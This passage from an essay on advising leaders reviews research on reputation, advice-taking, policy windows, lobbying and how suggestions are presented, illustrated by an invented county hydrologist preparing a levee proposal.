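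There is some empirical evidence of anti-herding. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* examined an Israeli survey that controlled what firms heard about the consensus on inflation, and found a significant tendency for their forecasts to move away from it. But a firm answering an inflation survey is in a very different position from a mayor weighing a recommendation, and the evidence on whether mayors behave like Levy's leader is still mostly theory and anecdote.

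### Leaders who ask too often

Vanity may stop leaders from asking for advice, but Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, argue that a leader with no vanity would ask too often, and that his advisers would then stop telling him the truth. They begin with a case study of Nokia's fall after the iPhone appeared. Top managers who were not technical experts routinely asked middle managers for information, but the middle managers saw how optimistic their superiors seemed about the current strategy and kept the warning signs to themselves. Catonini and Stepanov don't claim that their model fully explains what happened there.

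In this model, the advisers care only about looking competent, so each reports whatever seems most likely to prove true. Suppose everyone starts out 80% sure that the current strategy is right, and each adviser's own information is right 70% of the time. An adviser whose information points the other way still thinks the strategy is 63% likely to be right, so she endorses it. Every adviser therefore endorses the strategy whatever her own information suggests, and the leader learns nothing from their advice.

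A leader can avoid this by asking for advice only when he has doubts. Suppose his own information is right 75% of the time and has just contradicted the strategy. If the advisers can infer this from his request, their confidence in the strategy falls from 80% to 57%. An adviser's own information is then strong enough to determine whether she favors the strategy, and she reports it honestly.

A leader who doesn't care how he looks has trouble asking so sparingly, because more advice always seems worth having. One who wants to look well informed has a reason to hold back. When his own information confirms the common belief, he needs little help and can show that it does by not asking. He needs help more when his information contradicts that belief. A moderate concern for reputation therefore makes a request for advice a sign that he has doubts. With the numbers above, he could also ask in up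 to about 31% of the cases where his information confirms the strategy, and the advisers would still be honest. If he cares too much about his reputation, though, he stops asking even when he is in doubt, as in Levy's model.

How much a leader should care about his reputation depends on how uncertain people are about the organisation's strategy. In an earlier draft, Catonini and Stepanov (2016) recommend a leader who cares, but not too strongly, when the organisation seems to be on the right track, and one who cares more when there is more doubt. When there is a great deal of doubt, the leader's concern for his reputation hardly matters, because he badly needs advice and the advisers are willing to be honest without any special signal.

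They also found that improving the quality of advice can make a reputation-conscious leader less likely to ask for it. He would follow excellent advice whatever his own information was, so onlookers wouldn't credit a right decision to his ability.

The model's advisers are unusually selfish, but a hydrologist who cares whether people drown may speak up whatever the executive seems to believe. Catonini and Stepanov reply that even advisers who care about the decision may have to work to find things out, and will work less hard for a leader who seems to have made up his mind. In either case, it helps if the leader says what he is unsure of when he asks for advice. If he doesn't, the adviser can ask him.

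### Experiments on asking for and taking advice

Leaders may be wrong about how asking for advice looks. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer reported that people hold back from asking because they fear looking incompetent, but that others judge those who ask to be more competent than those who don't. The effect was stronger when the task was hard and when people asked an expert. It was also stronger when the person judging was the one asked, which suggests that flattery contributed. Voters who watch a mayor consult an engineer aren't flattered by it, so the finding is better evidence of how an adviser will see the leader than of how the public will.

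Power is a different obstacle, because it can make leaders discount advice even when nobody else knows about it. Researchers usually measure how much people discount advice by asking someone to estimate a quantity, showing them another person's estimate, and seeing how far they revise their own toward it. Someone who goes from 100 to 120 after seeing an estimate of 200 has given the advice a weight of 20%.

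See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll reported four such studies in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011). In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In the second, people reported their power and confidence, then did an estimation task. In the last two, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others before the task. In all four studies, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the fourth, they were also less accurate.

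*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012), by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reported four experiments that compared advice from experts with advice from novices. Participants who felt little or no power gave more weight to the experts' advice. Those who felt powerful discounted both kinds about equally, which the researchers attributed to confidence and a feeling of competing with the adviser. In the last experiment, the researchers prompted powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, and these participants gave more weight to the experts' advice than to the novices'.

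Gino co-wrote two of these three papers. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations. It still makes sense to rely more on See and her colleagues, who found the basic effect without her. All of this work also comes from a period when psychologists published many results that others later failed to reproduce, and most participants in the experiments had felt powerful for a few minutes rather than for years in office. The direction of the effect seems believable, but its size in a real ministry is unknown.

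If competitiveness is part of the problem, keeping the adviser out of public view solves only part of it, because the leader still knows the idea was hers. How she presents the idea to him also matters. Management researchers have compared suggestions made to managers in private and in public.

### When leaders want the expert to be visible

The county example leaves out blame. Suppose voters see both the recommendation and the result, and executives give equal weight to reputation and to being right. If an executive overruled the hydrologist and was wrong, voters still see a 42% chance that the executive is able. If the executive followed her and was wrong, they see only an 11% chance. The arithmetic is correct, because an able executive would usually have spotted her mistake. But few politicians would rely on it after a flood, because an executive who ignored the experts and let a suburb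 go under water is likely to be in much more trouble than one who did as they recommended.

Weaver's argument about blame applies most clearly to decisions that visibly hurt somebody. The commissions that closed American military bases are the best-known case of leaders wanting the public to see the experts' role.

By the 1980s many in Washington agreed that the United States had more military bases than it needed, but members of Congress fought to keep the ones in their own districts. A 1977 law gave them so many ways to delay closures that the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade. In 1988 Congress authorised an independent commission to choose which bases to close, and a 1990 law created further commissions for 1991, 1993 and 1995.

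Under the 1990 law, the defence secretary published a list of proposed closures, based on criteria he had announced. The commission held public hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject it as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Members could not trade votes to save individual bases, but a member could denounce the closure of his local base and vote against the list, knowing that it would probably survive. Congress never blocked a list, and the four rounds from 1988 to 1995 closed 97 major bases.

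Presidents could use the commission in the same way. In 1995 it added two large air force depots, in California and Texas, to the Pentagon's list of proposed closures. Bill Clinton, who faced re-election the next year, attacked the decision and then accepted the list, but promised to keep many of the jobs by moving the work to private contractors. His opponents accused him of bringing politics back into the process. The next round did not come until 2005, and Congress rejected the Pentagon's requests for another during the 2010s.

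The savings from closing bases were spread over every taxpayer in the country, so nobody in Congress could plausibly claim credit for them, while each town that lost a base knew which member to blame. It therefore helped members that the experts were visible. But the commissions were much more powerful than ordinary advisers, since their lists took effect unless somebody stopped them. A mayor who can ignore an expert's report gets less cover from it, because angry residents can fairly point out that he didn't have to follow it.

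### Questions about a particular leader and decision

An adviser can learn from whether a leader talks about his earlier decisions in terms of what got built or of having seen what the experts missed. If he talks about what the experts missed, she should check whether he has ever overruled someone in public, and whether he knew something they didn't. A leader with good information of his own may be right to overrule her, so she should find out what he knows before blaming vanity.

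Then she should consider who will know or could guess what she recommended. If the executive's deputy, the engineering department and the local paper all know that she wants a higher levee, marking the memo "confidential" won't do much to hide her influence. It might help to show him evidence that could have gone against her usual view, or to set out two options that she could honestly support. She should also ask what his audience thinks of people who listen to experts. A board of engineers and a crowd at a campaign rally may hold opposite views, and he may have to face both in the same week.

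Whether a leader's wish for credit helps advice depends partly on when the results will come in. In the example, private advice gives a weak executive a reputational reason to follow the hydrologist only because voters eventually find out whether he was right. But a flood may not test the levee for thirty years, and by then he will have retired. That leaves only his own wish to get the decision right, so the hydrologist might look for an earlier test that people can see, such as an independent inspection.

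An adviser should consider why the leader is asking for her advice. If he asks everyone about everything, she can't infer much from the request and should find out what he doubts before she answers. If he rarely asks, he is probably in some difficulty and may be unusually ready to listen. If he has the power to act but seems afraid of doing it badly, she should spend her time on how to carry out the plan.

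Finally, a leader's wish for credit can depend on who loses if he says yes. Raising the levee may offend only the people who wanted the money for something else, but widening the channel could mean knocking down forty houses. An executive who would happily announce the levee without naming the hydrologist may want her beside him when he announces the channel. She needs to know beforehand whether she is willing to be there, and whether he will still say afterwards that the decision was his.

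## Having a finished proposal ready when the leader needs one

A leader may want what an adviser recommends and still do nothing, because somebody has to turn the recommendation into a decision he can sign. For a levee, that means drawings, a price, a line in the budget and an answer for the farmer whose field is in the way. A county executive who hears a good argument for a levee in the week his budget is due will probably file the budget without it, but he can include it if his hydrologist has already done this work.

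### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known account of this kind of timing is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why some subjects get serious attention from government while others don't. He held 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book.

Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, perhaps after a flood or bad figures. In the policy stream, specialists develop, criticise and combine solutions. In the political stream, elections, new appointments and shifts in public mood change what leaders want and can get. A policy window is a chance to join the three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe this chance as often fleeting.

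Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast how quickly subjects reach the agenda in the United States with how slowly solutions develop, since these go through a long "softening" as specialists discuss them. A flood can put levees on an executive's agenda overnight, but surveying a levee takes months. Advisers therefore have to do much of the work before anyone asks for it, as safety teams at AI companies do when they build safeguards for models that don't exist yet. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone can use them.

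Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, drawing on a summary of Kingdon, lists several reasons policy windows close: the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people think they have fixed the problem, or no single alternative emerges. Advisers have some control over the last of these. If the hydrologist wants a higher levee and the county engineer wants a wider channel, and each sends a memo the week after a flood, the executive has a good excuse to commission a study. The two advisers would do better to argue it out beforehand, agree on a first step, and note where they still disagree.

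The main criticism of Kingdon's account is that windows are much easier to see afterwards than in advance. Monnet's wait for a crisis, for example, looks like foresight partly because the crisis came. When a policy passes, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment and call the combination a window, and when nothing passes, the historian can say that there was no window or that nobody used it. The account fits both outcomes unless the historian has said beforehand what would count as an open window. *John W. Kingdon*, a handbook chapter on the book, calls the window and the "coupling" of the streams potentially the book's most theoretically difficult parts.

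The criticism applies less to deadlines already on the calendar, such as budgets, summits and the expiry dates of laws. Schuman knew about his meeting of 10 May months ahead. When nobody can predict a window, the adviser has to guess whether preparation is worth the effort. Three weeks' work on a levee proposal is probably worth it even if the executive has only a one in five chance of ever needing it, but the hydrologist can't write one for every possible emergency.

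### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain why a politician might still need an outsider he already agrees with. They were puzzled that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already support them. If lobbying is persuasion, these legislators need it least, and if it is an exchange of campaign money for votes, the group is paying for votes it already has.

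The exchange theory has other difficulties. Neither party can enforce the bargain, and the sums are small. The median contribution from an American political action committee was well under $1,000, and one study estimated that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Think tanks and charities also get plenty of access, though they have no campaign money to give.

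Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators want to do more than they have time for. Influencing a policy takes work, and a legislator cares about several policies at once but has a small staff. A lobbyist who specialises in one or two subjects can give a legislator who shares his aim the policy analysis she would otherwise do herself, a count of likely votes, and labour such as drafting a speech or an amendment. This help lets her do more about her opinions without changing them. Because they want the same result, they have no bargain to enforce and he has little reason to mislead her.

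The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, avoid their opponents and seldom approach uncommitted legislators. Among equally keen allies, they should prefer those who can get the most done, such as committee leaders. Their help should make allies more active but not have this effect on anyone else. The leading model of lobbying as persuasion predicts instead that lobbyists on both sides will concentrate on undecided legislators and on weak supporters who might defect. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion or exchange makes sense when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote will settle the matter, and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom occur together.

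The subsidy makes credit easier to claim, though the theory does not require the legislator to want it. Hall and Deardorff point out that demanding legislative work lets a member claim credit credibly. A legislator who introduced a bill and led the debate has a better claim than one who only voted for it, even if a lobbyist wrote the bill and the speech. This applies even to the large programmes where Mayhew thought such claims mostly fail.

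The subsidy can also free a legislator to work on something else. In a simple version of the model, with invented numbers, a legislator's office has 100 hours and spends 20 of them on flooding. A lobbyist then provides finished research that would have taken the office 20 hours. The office now acts as if it had 120 hours, and it still wants to spend a fifth of them, or 24, on flooding. It spends only 4 of its own hours on flooding and moves the other 16 to different subjects. With the same help, an office that already spent 60 hours on flooding would raise its total by 12 hours instead of 4, so the lobbyist gains more by helping the legislator who already cares more about flooding.

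The lobbyist achieves even more if he matches each hour the office works with one of his own. Each hour the office spends on flooding then produces two hours' progress, so in this version of the model the first office still spends 20 hours of its own, and the lobbyist's 20 hours are all extra. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying usually works more like this, because a lobbyist needs the legislator's contacts, staff and right to introduce a bill. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to the oversight of government agencies, where lobbyists subsidise legislators who want to challenge an agency's decisions.

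The county already pays for the hydrologist's work, unlike a lobbyist's. But the executive's time is just as scarce, and he may also stop thinking about levees once he has a complete file. If she needs his budget office to help estimate the cost of the levee work, some of his staff will have put effort into the proposal before he decides.

### Who accepts ready-made bills

State legislatures in the United States are a good place to study the use of ready-made proposals because many of their members are part-time. Conservative activists founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in 1973. It brings companies and state legislators together to write "model bills" that the legislators can introduce in their own states. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas back from its meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare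 that 'It's mine.'"

Hertel-Fernandez (2014) quotes him in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* and uses a leaked ALEC scorecard for 1995. The scorecard listed 231 enactments, with 21 in Virginia and three in the median state. Hertel-Fernandez compared 49 states, using a survey of legislators from the same year. His model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and helping constituents, and about two where they spent the most. States with better-paid legislators, more money for staff and longer sessions enacted fewer of the bills, and so did more liberal states.

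He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those who led no committee took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, while those with three or more leadership posts took about 7%. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know the subject better. Ideology made a bigger difference, with a predicted share 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal. Some legislators might have introduced ALEC bills just to please business, knowing they would fail, so he repeated the analysis on bills that became law and found that committee leaders still relied on ALEC less.

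Hertel-Fernandez also concludes that a shortage of staff matters more among conservatives, but the evidence for this is weaker. In both of his main analyses, the term that should capture this difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted gaps are wider among conservatives largely because his models roughly multiply effects, so the same proportional change adds more bills where there are more to begin with.

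The scorecard covers a single year, and ALEC had a reason to exaggerate its success. But ALEC compiled it for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the entries for his ten states to real laws. It is harder to rule out that states with few legislative staff differ in some other way that makes them receptive to ALEC. Legislators' own accounts give a little support to the staffing explanation. ALEC was called a great resource by an Oregon representative whose only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week outside the session.

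Most ALEC bills that legislators introduce also don't become law. California and New York were among the five states where legislators introduced the most ALEC bills in 1995, but they ranked near the bottom for enacting them. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones came from the proposals, or about 15 laws for every 100 introductions.

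Government officials write bills too. Kroeger (2020), in *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers*, tracked bills that legislators in 11 states introduced at the request of state agencies. These made up 9% of the bills introduced and 21% of the laws. If both shares are drawn from the same set of bills, an agency's bill was about 2.7 times as likely to become law as other bills. Less professional legislatures used more agency bills, which agrees with the ALEC results.

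Committee chairs, however, introduced more agency bills, even though they relied less on ALEC. Kroeger compared how legislators' behaviour changed when they gained a position with how it changed among those who didn't (a difference-in-differences analysis). She found that chairs and majority-party members both carried more bills for agencies. One likely explanation is that any member can pick up an ALEC bill, while an agency looks for a sponsor who can get its bill passed, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Advisers may face the same choice, because the leaders who most need a finished proposal are sometimes the least able to get it adopted.

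Kroeger's later study of California, *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), suggests that a shortage of staff only partly explains why legislators use bills written by outsiders. California's legislature is full-time and has a large staff by American standards, but its members still took a great deal of text from outside. Bill analyses there can list a bill's sponsor, the outside person or organisation that wrote it and found a legislator to introduce it. Kroeger found sponsors on 40% of the bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 and on more than 60% of those that became law. Legislators used fewer sponsored bills as they gained experience.

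These figures don't prove that a ready-made draft makes a bill pass. Agencies may pick corrections that nobody would oppose, and groups may pick bills that were already likely to pass. In California, the link between sponsorship and passage remained after Kroeger matched sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones, but matching can only account for differences that the researcher can measure.

In Washington, agencies do much of this work privately. For *Agencies as Legislators*, Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff and found them deeply involved in writing and reviewing bills. *Legislating in the Shadows* (Walker, 2017) describes the confidential "technical drafting assistance" that agencies give on bills from congressional staff, which helps Congress avoid accidentally disrupting existing law. *Ghostwriting Federalism* (Zimmerman, 2024) describes how federal agencies also write model laws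 for the states.

A leader who accepts a finished proposal because he is short of staff and time will also find it hard to check. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate, said that even some of his fellow progressives had introduced ALEC bills, because they had heard only one side and had no staff to find the other. Kroeger (2026) argues in *Ghostwriting Legislation* that democracy may suffer when elected officials have to rely heavily on outsiders for good bills. An adviser who writes for an overworked leader should therefore include the best case against her own proposal, since probably nobody else in his office has time to look for it.

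### Preparing the proposal

These studies support a fairly definite order of steps for preparing a proposal, though they don't cover drafting in detail. In this invented example, it is October and the hydrologist believes the county's levee is too low.

She first looks for a date when the executive must make a decision. The county council votes on the capital budget in June, but departments have to send in their requests by 1 March. A state fund that would pay 40% of the cost closes on 15 February. Her deadline is therefore in early February, four months before the vote everyone else is watching.

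Next she writes the statement the executive would read out. In her first draft she promises "improved flood resilience", then finds she can't say which streets would benefit. After a week with the maps, she can write that the county will raise the levee by a metre within two years and protect 1,900 homes. She also drafts the resolution the council would have to pass.

Then she works out the cost with the budget office. Raising the levee would cost $11 million, of which the state might pay $4.4 million, and maintaining it would cost $150,000 a year. The budget office noticed that her own estimate had left out the maintenance.

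She lists the people likely to object and tries to answer each one. The finance director will ask what happens if the state refuses, so she includes the full cost to the county. A councillor from across the river will ask whether a higher levee would send the water to his side. She runs the flood model again and finds that it would raise the water there by about three centimetres, enough to reach six houses. She adds the cost of protecting them to the estimate, which still rounds to $11 million. If she had left this out, the councillor's engineer might have found it in May.

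Finally, she prepares a smaller version, which raises only the lowest stretch of the levee to the level of the rest. It costs $4 million, works by itself, and doesn't get in the way of finishing the job later. The more obvious compromise, raising the whole levee by half a metre, would save only $2 million compared with the full project because the contractor would need the same access roads, and somebody would have to do the job again later.

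| Version | Cost | Chance that water comes over in a given year | Chance that it does so at least once in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the levee as it is | none | 4% | 71% |
| Raise the lowest stretch | $4 million | 2% | 45% |
| Raise the whole levee by a metre | $11 million | 0.5% | 14% |

She could lose the larger project by showing the executive the table. The first $4 million lowers the yearly risk by two percentage points, but the next $7 million lowers it by only one and a half, so he might reasonably stop at the first stage if he is short of money. She should show him the comparison anyway, along with the 45% chance that would remain.

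In November a river floods a town in the next county. A reporter asks the executive what he will do about his own levee, and the council meets in three days. The hydrologist hasn't finished answering the objections, but she can send him the statement, the costs and the table that evening. He may still reject the proposal, but without one he would most likely have promised a review.

### How a finished proposal can fail

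A finished proposal can go out of date. If building costs rise by 6% a year, an $11 million levee costs about $13.1 million after three years, and an executive who announces the old price will remember that the hydrologist gave it to him. The state fund may also have closed, or a new executive may regard the plan as his predecessor's. The hydrologist can date every figure and check them all once a year. She also shouldn't wait for a perfect crisis if an ordinary budget round would do.

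Some proposals solve the adviser's problem but not the leader's. Kingdon's specialists often have a favourite solution and look for a problem to attach it to. Suppose storm drains have flooded several hundred basements and the executive is getting angry calls. A higher levee would do nothing for those basements, but a hydrologist who has wanted one for years might present it as the answer because floods are in the news. The executive would discover at the next heavy rain that it hadn't helped. Before sending her proposal, she should ask whether it would solve his problem if it worked exactly as she promises. If it wouldn't, she can help with the drains first or wait, since a leader who has no use for a plan may not reply even if the plan is good, as Monnet found with Bidault.

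A leader may also announce the proposal but drop the costly part. The executive might promise the full metre and pay only for a survey, or build the levee and cut the $150,000 for maintenance once press coverage ends. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as successful when a government chooses an idea over its competitors and formally adopts it as policy. By that definition, a levee that the council approved but never funded could count as a success.

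Careful drafting makes it harder for the executive to drop the maintenance quietly. The hydrologist can put the money for construction and maintenance in the same resolution, and write the amount and the starting date into the executive's statement. She can also explain in her paper which cuts would leave the plan workable and which would ruin it. The executive can still cross out the maintenance, but he would have to do it in a document that the council is about to read.

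## Presenting advice so that the leader can adopt it as their own

By now the hydrologist has a costed proposal and a draft resolution, but she still has to decide where to bring up the levee and how to present it. She could raise it at the executive's weekly meeting with his nine department heads, or ask for twenty minutes alone with him first. She could tell him what she thinks he should do, ask him a question, or offer him a choice. Management researchers have compared several of these approaches, and psychologists have studied how people come to believe that someone else's idea was their own.

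### In private or in front of others

Management researchers use the term "voice" for an employee raising an idea or a concern with a manager. In *Keeping It Between Us* (2020), Isaakyan, Sherf, Tangirala and Guenter reported five studies of how managers react to voice in private and in public, and concluded that managers are less likely to endorse a suggestion made in public. They attribute this to image threat, a manager's worry that onlookers will think less of their competence. A suggestion usually implies that the present arrangement isn't good enough, and the manager is usually responsible for it. If the hydrologist tells the weekly meeting that the levee is too low, nine department heads also hear that the executive has left it too low. In Maryland Smith's *Have Something To Say?* (2021), Tangirala said managers feel that they "lose control of the conversation and look inept in front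 of everyone".

A manager who knows and trusts an employee tends to take a public suggestion from her as an attempt to help, but the same words from someone he hardly knows can sound like an attack. In a 2020 article for RSM, the Rotterdam business school where she taught, Isaakyan pointed out that the employees a manager hardly knows are the most likely to see things differently from him. But they rarely get time alone with him, so a meeting may be their only chance to make a suggestion.

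The effect of making a suggestion privately is modest and shows clearly only in some of the studies. In the scenario experiments, researchers chose the setting and participants reacted to an invented suggestion. The correlation between a public setting and endorsement was about −0.2. If half the suggestions were public and the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen private suggestion would receive more endorsement than a randomly chosen public one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In two other studies, participants recalled real suggestions, and the raw correlations were only about −0.02 and −0.10, equivalent to about 51 and 56 times in 100.

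The claim that managers respond worse to public suggestions therefore rests mostly on the experiments. There are at least two possible explanations for the gap between the experiments and the correlations, and the correlations can't show which is right. In real offices, employees choose the setting, and they may save the suggestions most likely to embarrass a manager for a private talk. Private suggestions would then be harder to accept on average, which would hide some of the harm an audience does. Or people may react more strongly to an audience in a written scenario than they do at work, where they have known everyone in the room for years.

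Raising an issue publicly could also help. Dutton and Ashford (1993), in *Selling Issues to Top Management*, suggested that this makes leaders more accountable for responding, because other people know that they heard about the issue. For example, an executive can forget a private warning about a levee more easily than one that nine department heads wrote down.

Isaakyan and her colleagues tested the accountability view against image threat, since the two predict opposite results. Their results favoured image threat, and none of the raw correlations they found between a public setting and endorsement was clearly positive. But a correlation near zero could also result from two effects that cancel out. For example, if image threat alone produced a correlation of −0.12 and accountability alone produced +0.10, together they would come to about −0.02, which is what one of the recall studies found.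 The −0.12 and +0.10 are invented, and nobody has shown that the effects cancelled out this way. The studies also measured how managers received a suggestion, while accountability might matter more afterwards, when leaders have to fund what they promised.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Public versus Private Voice*, Isaakyan (2018) found that employees who generally speak up in public have a greater capacity to change their work group or organisation in the long run than those who generally do so in private. This may be because colleagues who hear an idea take it up even when the manager bristles, or because people who already have influence feel safer speaking in meetings. The finding is about people's habits, so it doesn't show that a particular suggestion would have done better in public.

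The dissertation also found that employees whom a manager trusts tend to raise issues privately, no matter how open the manager seems to public discussion. These employees would risk the least by speaking publicly. If they all raise their doubts only in private, people in the meeting hear less disagreement than there is, and colleagues can't point out mistakes in those doubts.

For the levee, it makes sense for the hydrologist to talk to the executive alone before talking to the department heads. In private, the executive can react badly, ask basic questions and change his mind without an audience. In Levy's model, a leader who wants to look able also has less reason to defy advice that onlookers never hear. At the meeting, the executive can introduce the levee himself, and the county engineer can challenge the flood model. The executive will also have told nine people that he intends to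 act, which gives the hydrologist some of the accountability that Dutton and Ashford had in mind.

### Hints, questions and direct proposals

When an adviser is alone with the executive, she might hint. If she says "I see the next county is raising its levee," he is free to draw the conclusion himself, but he may well draw none. "We should raise the levee by a metre within two years" is hard to misunderstand, but she would be telling a superior what to do.

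*Say it as it is* (Lam, Lee and Sui, 2019) sets out two competing hypotheses, that a direct suggestion might threaten the manager or that it might win support because the manager understands it. Lam, Lee and Sui ran an experiment and a field study in the United States, and another field study in China. The field studies took place at a support management company and a solar energy manufacturer, according to *How Employees Can Speak Up and Have Their Voices Heard*, a summary by the consultancy CMA.

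Direct suggestions won more endorsement in the two American studies when the speaker was credible, and in the Chinese study when the speaker was polite. *Say what you need to say*, a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same research, adds that managers were still more likely to endorse direct and even impolite suggestions from people they considered credible. CMA attributes the importance of politeness in the Chinese study to Chinese working culture. That may be right, but the companies also differed in industry and much else, and one firm in each country is a weak basis for comparing cultures.

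Another weakness of the field studies is that people may speak more directly to managers who already like their ideas. The experiment avoids this problem, though its participants faced no decision as expensive as a levee. Still, the results are encouraging for expert advisers, who usually start with some credibility, but perhaps not on every subject they discuss. The executive probably believes the hydrologist about river levels, so she can be blunt about those. He may trust her less on how the council will vote, so she would do better to ask him about that.

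An adviser can also be direct without sounding certain. For example, "I think we should raise the levee by a metre, though I'd like another month of data" makes a clear proposal but is tentative about the evidence. Jung (2014), in *Employee Voice and Recipients’ Appraisals/Reactions*, found in two experiments that tentative wording did better than assertive wording. This seems to conflict with the result for directness, but they could both hold if managers want to know exactly what an employee is proposing but dislike hearing it as an order. In any case, an adviser should sound as certain as the evidence warrants.

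An adviser can also phrase a complete proposal as a question. In *Challenging the status quo in a non‐challenging way*, Lam, Romney and colleagues (2023) studied suggestions and concerns that employees phrased as questions, which they call "voice inquiry". They surveyed 373 employees and 178 leaders at a transport company several times, then gave written scenarios to 243 full-time workers. Leaders endorsed ideas more when employees phrased them as questions, apparently because the questions made leaders feel more powerful. The effect was strongest with dominant leaders.

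This finding seems to conflict with the experiments in which people who felt powerful took less advice. One possible explanation is that a question makes a leader feel less in competition with the adviser. But Lam and Romney's team measured support for a suggestion, not whether people acted on it in full. A leader could warmly support the idea of a higher levee and still cut the recommended height in half.

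With a dominant executive, the hydrologist might ask, "Could we raise the levee by a metre within two years?" The question states the action, the height and the deadline. A vaguer question, such as "Have we thought about the levee lately?", is also polite but lacks the clarity that seems to make direct proposals work. If he asks what she thinks, she should answer plainly.

### How people come to think an idea is theirs

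Leaders sometimes sincerely believe they thought of something an adviser told them. Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy developed the standard way of studying it in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting ideas, and later each tries to recall only their own. Then they try to think of ideas that nobody in the group has mentioned. The experimenter counts how often they include someone else's idea in each task.

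In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), Stark, Perfect and Newstead had participants return to ideas from an earlier group session. Participants pictured a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, and listened to a third quarter again. Improving other people's ideas greatly increased the number that participants later recalled as their own.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) then asked whether this happens because people adapt an idea to their own lives. In their first experiment, groups of four students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student gave four ideas for each object. The students then took a quarter of the ideas and wrote three improvements to each that would make them more likely to use it themselves. For another quarter, they wrote three improvements to each that would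 make an older adult more likely to use it. They imagined a third quarter and did nothing more with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas and were told not to guess. The second experiment used more practical subjects, such as how to improve the university and the city centre.

| What students did with the ideas | Other people's ideas claimed, experiment 1 | Other people's ideas claimed, experiment 2 |
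|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined them | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved them for their own use | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved them for an older person's use | 1.35 | 1.59 |

The figures are averages per student, from 27 students in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Improving ideas, rather than imagining them, more than doubled the number that students wrongly claimed as their own. It made no difference whom the improvements were for. In a full group of four, each row covers twelve ideas from other people, so students in the first experiment claimed about 2% of the ideas they had done nothing with and about 11% of those they had improved. In the second experiment, they claimed about 5% and 13%.

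Perfect and Stark's explanation is that people identify their own ideas partly by remembering the work of producing them. Thinking of an improvement takes similar work, so a week later people can easily mistake improving an idea for having produced it. The pair's earlier experiments fit this account. Improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times as many false claims of ownership as the baseline, and a longer delay also increased the effect. Offering people money to avoid mistakes didn't eliminate it. When participants only imagined ideas that someone else had already improved, they claimed no more of them than usual. These claims didn't depend on whether participants thought an idea was good or whether its source had said they were an expert.

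If this applied directly to the county, the executive would be more likely to remember the levee as his own idea after working on it himself than after reading a polished memo. The hydrologist's expertise wouldn't prevent him from mistaking her idea for his own, and he might do so honestly.

People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, had pairs of people produce ideas and later asked them to recall either their own or their partner's. Participants attributed their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. An earlier experiment had found the same for unimproved ideas and the reverse for improved ones, but Hollins and colleagues considered it inconclusive because it had also varied how expert the partner seemed. They also cite older research by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly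 on how people divide credit for joint work, such as housework between spouses or a thesis between student and supervisor. Each person tended to claim more than half the credit, so the shares often added up to more than the whole.

### From students to leaders

An executive is probably less likely to mistake the adviser's levee idea for their own than the students were to claim someone else's new use for a brick. The students heard dozens of short ideas in an hour and had nothing on paper to consult afterwards. The executive will hear about the levee many times over several months, from a river specialist whose name is on the memo, and few executives would forget that they have never run a flood model. Even in the experiments, students wrongly claimed only slightly more than one in ten of the other people's ideas they had improved.

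Other differences might make the effect stronger in office. A leader hears many proposals, changes a lot of them and may not speak about them in public for a year. His staff have little reason to correct him when he misremembers. Nobody seems to have measured the net result of these differences, so the size of the effect among leaders is unknown.

The experiments also didn't measure adoption. The students claimed an idea as their own after working on it, but no one asked whether they would spend money on it or defend it to an angry audience. A leader who has put effort into a proposal will plausibly fight harder for it, but that would be a separate effect and wouldn't require any confusion about who thought of it. Schuman knew that Monnet had brought him the coal and steel plan, and he still treated the decision as his own.

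A leader can honestly call a decision his own if he understood the proposal and could have refused it, so his adviser does not need to make him forget her part in it.

### One recommendation or several options

A single recommendation leaves the leader to say yes or no. This works when any competent expert would give the same answer, or when he has to decide within hours. If a crack has appeared in the levee, the hydrologist should tell the executive to close the riverside road rather than send him four traffic schemes.

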